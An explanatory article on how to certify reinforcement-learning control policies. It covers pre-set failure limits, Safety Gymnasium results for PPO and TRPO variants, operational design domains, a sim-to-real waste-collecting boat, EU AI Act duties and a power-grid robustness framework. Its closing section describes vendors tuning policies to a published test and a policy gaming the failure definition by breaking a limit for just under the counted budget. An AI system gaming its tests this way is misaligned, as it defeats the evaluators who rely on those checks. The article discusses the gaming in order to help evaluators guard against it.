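The evaluator should write down the requirements before seeing any results. A manager who already knows that Fast is the quickest policy could easily find reasons to allow 10 collisions instead of 2. Limits should be based on the hazard, such as the acceleration that spills a mug of coffee, not on what the available policies can do. The evaluator also needs the limits to calculate how many episodes to run, and a 90 per cent confidence level is no longer valid if someone adjusts the limit to fit the data.

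The written plan should define what counts as a failure and specify the perturbations and their sizes, the number of episodes, and what happens to interrupted runs. It should also specify which results would lead to approval, restricted approval or rejection.

### Twelve policies under one rule

In October 2026, GS and colleagues applied minimum requirements of this kind to three Safety Gymnasium tasks. In SafetyAnt, a four-legged robot has to run without breaking a speed limit. In SafetyCar, a car-like robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and in SafetyPointGoal, a simpler robot has to do the same. They used PPO, TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a similar safety penalty to PPO.

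An episode failed if the robot missed its task or its constraint cost exceeded a budget of 100. A policy passed if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate was at most 5 per cent. The nominal results come from 10,000 episodes per policy.

| Task | Policy | Missed task | Over budget | Either | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnt | PPO | 15.6% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 99.3% | Fail |
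| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 79.7% | 80.9% | 81.8% | Fail |
| | TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Fail |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Pass |
| SafetyCar | PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | Fail |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% | Fail |
| | TRPO | 0.0% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 20.6% | Fail |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail |
| SafetyPointGoal | PPO | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% | Fail |
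| | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% | Fail |
| | TRPO | 0.0% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.1% | Fail |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Pass |

On SafetyAnt, TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian both complete the task almost always, but TRPO exceeds the safety budget in nearly every episode and TRPO-Lagrangian in none. Both would pass a test of task success alone. On SafetyPointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian is as safe as TRPO-Lagrangian but misses the goal seven times as often, so a test of safety alone would not distinguish them.

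A Pareto comparison would have been less decisive. On SafetyCar, TRPO-Lagrangian dominates PPO-Lagrangian, but PPO remains undominated because it never misses the goal, even though it exceeds the budget in one episode in five. PPO dominates TRPO, but by only 18 episodes in 10,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

TRPO-Lagrangian was narrowly rejected on SafetyCar. It failed in 460 episodes, a rate below 5 per cent, but the upper bound on that rate was 5.1 per cent. GS and colleagues had applied the Bonferroni correction for a grid of nine conditions. Without it, the bound would have been about 4.9 per cent and the policy would have passed. With the correction, the policy would have passed at the same observed failure rate if it had been tested on about 15,500 episodes.

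The study's other grids include two fresh runs of the same unperturbed test, with failure rates of 4.8 and 4.6 per cent. Pooling all 30,000 episodes gives a corrected bound just under 5 per cent, so the policy's true failure rate is probably a little below the limit. But pooling the data only after a rejection changes the rule to suit the result. The plan could instead have allowed one larger repeat test of borderline policies, with the permitted error divided between the two tests.

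The safety budget affected the verdicts much more than the correction did. GS and colleagues recalculated TRPO-Lagrangian's results for several budgets. The table gives the average upper bound over nine settings of a small, bounded perturbation.

| Safety budget | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnt | 79.5% | 37.6% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| SafetyCar | 46.4% | 22.0% | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| SafetyPointGoal | 47.5% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 1.5% |

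By these averages, the policy would pass on none of the three tasks with a budget of 50, on two with a budget of 100 and on all three with a budget of 250. The cost limit in training was 25, but it applied to the average cost, whereas the test checks each episode separately. A policy that averaged exactly 25 would therefore exceed 25 in many episodes. The study gives no physical reason for choosing a budget of 100, and a real evaluator would need one.

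### From a grid of tests to an operational design domain

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is approved to operate. To map one, GS and colleagues tested each policy at every combination of three levels of action noise and three levels of sensor noise. They marked a combination as certified if its corrected upper bound was at most 5 per cent. The Bonferroni correction is needed here because every certified combination is a separate claim.

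These are TRPO-Lagrangian's failure rates on SafetyPointGoal under Gaussian noise, with sizes as a share of each quantity's range.

| | No sensor noise | 5% sensor noise | 10% sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action noise | 2.9% | 38.9% | 67.4% |
| 5% action noise | 3.1% | 39.7% | 67.3% |
| 10% action noise | 3.0% | 39.6% | 68.2% |

Only the first column passes, so the certified domain is action noise of up to 10 per cent with perfect sensors, which no physical robot has. The policy might tolerate sensor noise of 1 or 2 per cent, but the grid has no points between 0 and 5 per cent, so an evaluator would have to test levels in that range before using this result.

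In the certified column, the requirement takes priority over return, so TRPO's higher return cannot compensate for failing about four times as often as TRPO-Lagrangian. With 10 per cent action noise, TRPO averages a return of 27.0 and fails in 11.8 per cent of episodes, while TRPO-Lagrangian averages 21.6 and fails in 3.0 per cent.

Sensor noise can make a failing policy look safer, because a robot that can no longer run properly is unlikely to break a speed limit. On SafetyCar, 5 per cent noise lowers PPO's budget violations from 19.5 to 14.6 per cent but raises its task failures from 0 to 70 per cent of episodes. On SafetyAnt, the same noise reduces TRPO's violations from 99.8 per cent to zero but raises its task failures to 94 per cent.

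A certified region can have gaps, where a policy fails under one condition but passes under harsher ones. On SafetyCar, TRPO-Lagrangian narrowly fails without noise but passes with Gaussian action noise of 5 or 10 per cent. When mass and friction vary between episodes, it passes if the maximum variation is 25 per cent but fails if it is 0, 10 or 50 per cent. The failure rates in all these cases lie between 4.3 and 5.3 per cent, so small chance differences determine whether the policy passes. It makes little sense to approve a robot for noisy motors but not for good ones, so a sensible rule is to start from nominal conditions, extend the domain one setting at a time, and stop at the first failure in each direction.

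The domain also includes the layout of hazards and goals. When GS and colleagues rearranged these on SafetyCar, TRPO-Lagrangian's failure rate rose to 18.9 per cent in the layouts they called mild and 15.8 per cent in those they called hard. An approval that specified only noise levels would allow the operator to move the robot to a room where it fails far more often.

The operator must also be able to tell when the robot is leaving its domain. A limit such as "sensor noise below 2 per cent" is hard to check during a shift. Conditions such as a dry floor, a load below 5 kilograms and a camera cleaned that morning are easier to enforce, but the evaluator must show by testing that they keep the noise within the certified range.

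### Limits of the evidence

These results come from one training seed per algorithm, so they cannot be used to rank the algorithms. All tests took place in simulation, and GS and colleagues acknowledge that what the certified domains mean in practice still has to be established in a real deployment.

The lower bounds on return, such as −273 for PPO on SafetyPointGoal with action noise, are too loose to support a deployment decision. They apply to the average over many episodes, so individual episodes can earn less, although GS and colleagues describe the bound as the minimum reward the agent would receive.

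Average return is still useful because reaching the goal is a lenient test. With 10 per cent uniform noise on both sensors and actions, TRPO fails the SafetyPointGoal task in 4.4 per cent of episodes, so it would narrowly pass a 5 per cent limit if task failure were the only criterion. But its return is 4.6, compared with 27.0 under action noise alone. A minimum return set in advance would detect this decline.

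The text describes TRPO-Lagrangian as unreliable on SafetyCar when its actions arrive late, but in the detailed results it passes in seven of the nine delayed settings, including all three with the longest delay of five steps. Its average return falls from 23.4 to 18.6 at that delay, which may be the reason for the description. It therefore helps to check which metric a claim about reliability is based on.

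The perturbations described as adversarial also seem weak. On SafetyAnt, TRPO-Lagrangian fails in 3.1 per cent of episodes when adversarial perturbations change its observations by up to 6 per cent, but in 91 per cent under uniform random noise of 5 per cent. If both tests use the same scale and the random noise never exceeds its stated size, the attack could have produced the same noise, so it missed perturbations far more harmful than those it found. If the scales differ, the two results can't be compared. Either way, they don't justify treating the certified region as protection against the worst case.

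### From the simulator to the water

Approving a policy based on simulation means assuming the real machine will respond to the same conditions in roughly the same way. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) tested this assumption on a small two-hulled boat that collects floating waste. They trained a PPO policy in one simulator, checked it in another with independently written physics, and then ran it on the water.

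The researchers used 14 test conditions, each with the same 15 target positions, which gave 210 simulated trials and 210 matching field trials. A virtual camera supplied the target positions in both, so image recognition could not cause differences between them. A trial succeeded if the boat's centre came within 15 centimetres of the target on its first approach. The researchers measured energy as the total thruster command per metre of distance to the target.

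| Condition | Success, simulated | Success, field | Energy, simulated | Energy, field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 100% | 100% | 32.5 | 32.9 |
| Right thruster at half strength | 100% | 93% | 52.2 | 53.1 |
| Off-centre load | 100% | 100% | 35.6 | 41.0 |
| Moderate combined disturbance | 100% | 100% | 38.6 | 45.6 |
| Strong combined disturbance | 100% | 100% | 57.1 | 54.9 |
| Policy trained without thruster lag | 93% | 73% | 58.5 | 64.4 |

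The 14 conditions ranked in nearly the same order in simulation as in the field. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical, is about 0.95 for energy and 0.84 for unnecessary turning. Success rates could not have shown this, because the main policy succeeded in every simulated trial. They are also imprecise, because even 15 successes in 15 field trials are compatible, at 90 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent.

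The study contains only two policies, so it provides much less evidence about whether simulation ranks policies correctly. The alternative policy (last row of the table) was worse than the main one in both settings. This showed up in simulation because the simulator included a lag that Batista and colleagues had found by measuring the signals reaching the motors. The boat's microcontroller slows changes of command, so going from full reverse to full forward takes up to two seconds. The alternative policy was trained in a simulator without this lag, and would probably have scored well if tested there. A simulated ranking is likely to hold on the real system only if the simulator includes the property that makes the policies perform differently.

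Absolute values transferred less well than the order. The boat used 18 per cent more energy than the simulator predicted under the moderate combined disturbance, and 4 per cent less under the strong one. The real boat used more energy even though its off-centre load was lighter, at 5.2 kilograms compared with 6.25 in the simulator. If a requirement concerns battery life, the evaluator should therefore measure it in the field or allow a generous margin. The reported gaps are differences between averages, so errors in opposite directions on different targets cancel out.

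Batista and colleagues then tested the whole system. In simulation the boat collected all 100 virtual targets, and in four field runs with the virtual camera it collected all 20. With the real camera and real plastic bottles, it collected 35 of 40 on its own. An operator had to steer it to the other five after the wind pushed them out of the search area. The virtual targets had stayed still, and the module that selected the next bottle kept no record of bottles that had left the camera's view. These failures came from a part of the system other than the control policy, which had passed almost every test.

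### Staged release and re-testing

Batista and colleagues added one source of realism at a time, so they could usually tell what had caused a new failure. A release can follow the same pattern, starting in shadow mode, where the policy computes commands while a person or an older controller drives the machine. This exposes faulty sensor connections and absurd commands at little risk, but it reveals little about stability because the policy's commands never affect its next observation. The next stage might be a fenced area at low speed with someone at the stop button, followed by normal speed and then a second site.

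Each stage needs its own condition for moving to the next. If serious incidents occur independently and at a constant rate, $t$ hours without one show with 90 per cent confidence that the rate is below $2.3/t$ per hour. Showing that incidents happen less than once per 100 hours therefore takes 230 incident-free hours. Ten robots could complete these in 23 hours each, but the result would apply only to the sites and weather they had encountered. The plan should also state what would return the robots to an earlier stage.

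Approval covers one policy on one machine. Retraining from a different seed produces a new policy, and a replacement motor or an extra sensor filter changes the closed loop even if the network stays the same. Any of these changes requires a new test, as does use outside the approved domain. GS and colleagues consider policies that run on a vendor's servers, where the vendor could update the network without the customer noticing. The contract should require notice of every update, and the customer can replay a stored set of observations each day to check that the actions have not changed.

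A re-test can be shorter than the original if it focuses on the conditions closest to the limits. But it needs some new starting states as well as the old ones, or developers will gradually tune the policy to the old set. Machines also wear, so the evaluator should repeat part of the test at fixed intervals even when nobody has changed anything.

### European law and a framework for power grids

Some evaluators must also meet legal requirements. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and their developers must take measures against attacks, including inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't specify a maximum failure rate or the size of perturbation a system must withstand.

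These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in the electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, propose measurements for testing what the Act describes only in general terms. They used Grid2Op, a simulator of electricity networks, to test a trained agent that recommends ways to relieve overloaded power lines. The test network had 14 nodes, and each of the 35 episodes lasted up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or 28 days.

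The perturbations altered the agent's measurements but not the simulated grid. One program introduced random faults, such as a missing reading or a wrong value that lasted half an hour on average. Another adjusted all the readings by up to 10 per cent in the direction that made the agent's preferred action look worse. A third learned when and how to interfere, and could also replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number.

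Tjhay and colleagues measured robustness by comparing total reward, survival time (the number of steps before a grid failure) and reward per action with their unperturbed values. They also counted how often the agent changed its decision. Under the adjusted readings and most levels of random faults, total reward and survival time generally stayed above 90 per cent of their unperturbed values. Under the learned perturbations, all three measures fell below 30 per cent. The adjusted readings were therefore far from the worst case, and they changed only 1.7 decisions per 1,000 steps, compared with 6.1 for even the mildest random faults.

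To assess recovery, Tjhay and colleagues measured the time from the start of a perturbation to the lowest reward, and from there to the highest reward that followed. They also measured the area between the perturbed and unperturbed reward curves. These metrics are harder to interpret. The average time to the lowest reward was between 424 and 480 steps under every program, although the programs did very different amounts of damage. Reward has a lowest point in any period, even without a perturbation, so this measure may partly reflect ordinary variation.

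The learned perturbations also caused the fewest drops in reward, at 0.38 per 1,000 steps, compared with 0.64 to 0.88 for random faults. The agent lasted less than 30 per cent as long under the learned perturbations, and there are no drops or recoveries to record after a grid fails.

The framework provides measurements but does not set thresholds for passing. Tjhay and colleagues leave that to future work with the people responsible for the grid. Until they or a standards body set thresholds, a company could report all these metrics and still have no agreed basis for claiming that its agent is robust enough.

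### Cost, selective reporting and tuning to the test

The time needed to test a policy with several metrics depends mainly on the number of conditions, because many metrics can be computed from one recording. On SafetyCar, GS and colleagues tested each policy in about 65 distinct settings, for a total of 650,000 episodes. At one minute per episode, the same test on a real robot would take well over a year of continuous running. Most teams can therefore run large grids only in simulation and have to focus hardware trials on a few conditions.

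Much of this testing is avoidable. TRPO fails nearly every episode on SafetyAnt. If its true failure rate were 5 per cent, its first two episodes would both fail only once in 400 tests. An evaluator can stop testing and reject a policy at any time without raising the chance of a wrong approval, although stopping too early will reject some good policies. Only policies near the limit then need large samples. For a toy robot that cannot hurt anyone, a few dozen nominal episodes may be all the testing worth doing.

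A longer list of metrics also gives a vendor more chances to find a flattering result. If two policies are equally good on 20 independent metrics, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one metric will show a statistically significant advantage for the vendor's policy. The vendor of TRPO-Lagrangian for SafetyCar could truthfully advertise that it passed with 10 per cent action noise and omit that it failed without noise. Buyers should ask for the plan written before the test and for the result in every cell of the grid. Dropping the extra metrics would not solve the problem, because a vendor who reports only average return can still choose a favourable task, seed or point in training.

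Developers can also tune a policy to a published test. If they know the evaluator will use white noise, they can train the policy to handle that but not a slowly drifting sensor. The evaluator can publish the requirements and the types of fault but keep the exact waveforms, layouts and random seeds secret. The secret cases must still be faults that the machine could plausibly meet, or the evaluator would reject policies for irrelevant weaknesses.

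Repeated submissions make even a secret test less reliable. Suppose a vendor submits 20 different policies, each with a true failure rate of exactly 5 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 88 per cent. The evaluator should record every submission, use new episodes each time, and divide the test's permitted error probability among the attempts.

A policy can also exploit the definition of failure. With a budget of 100 steps per episode, a robot that breaks a limit for 99 steps in every episode has no recorded violations, so the evaluator should also cap how far the robot may exceed the limit.
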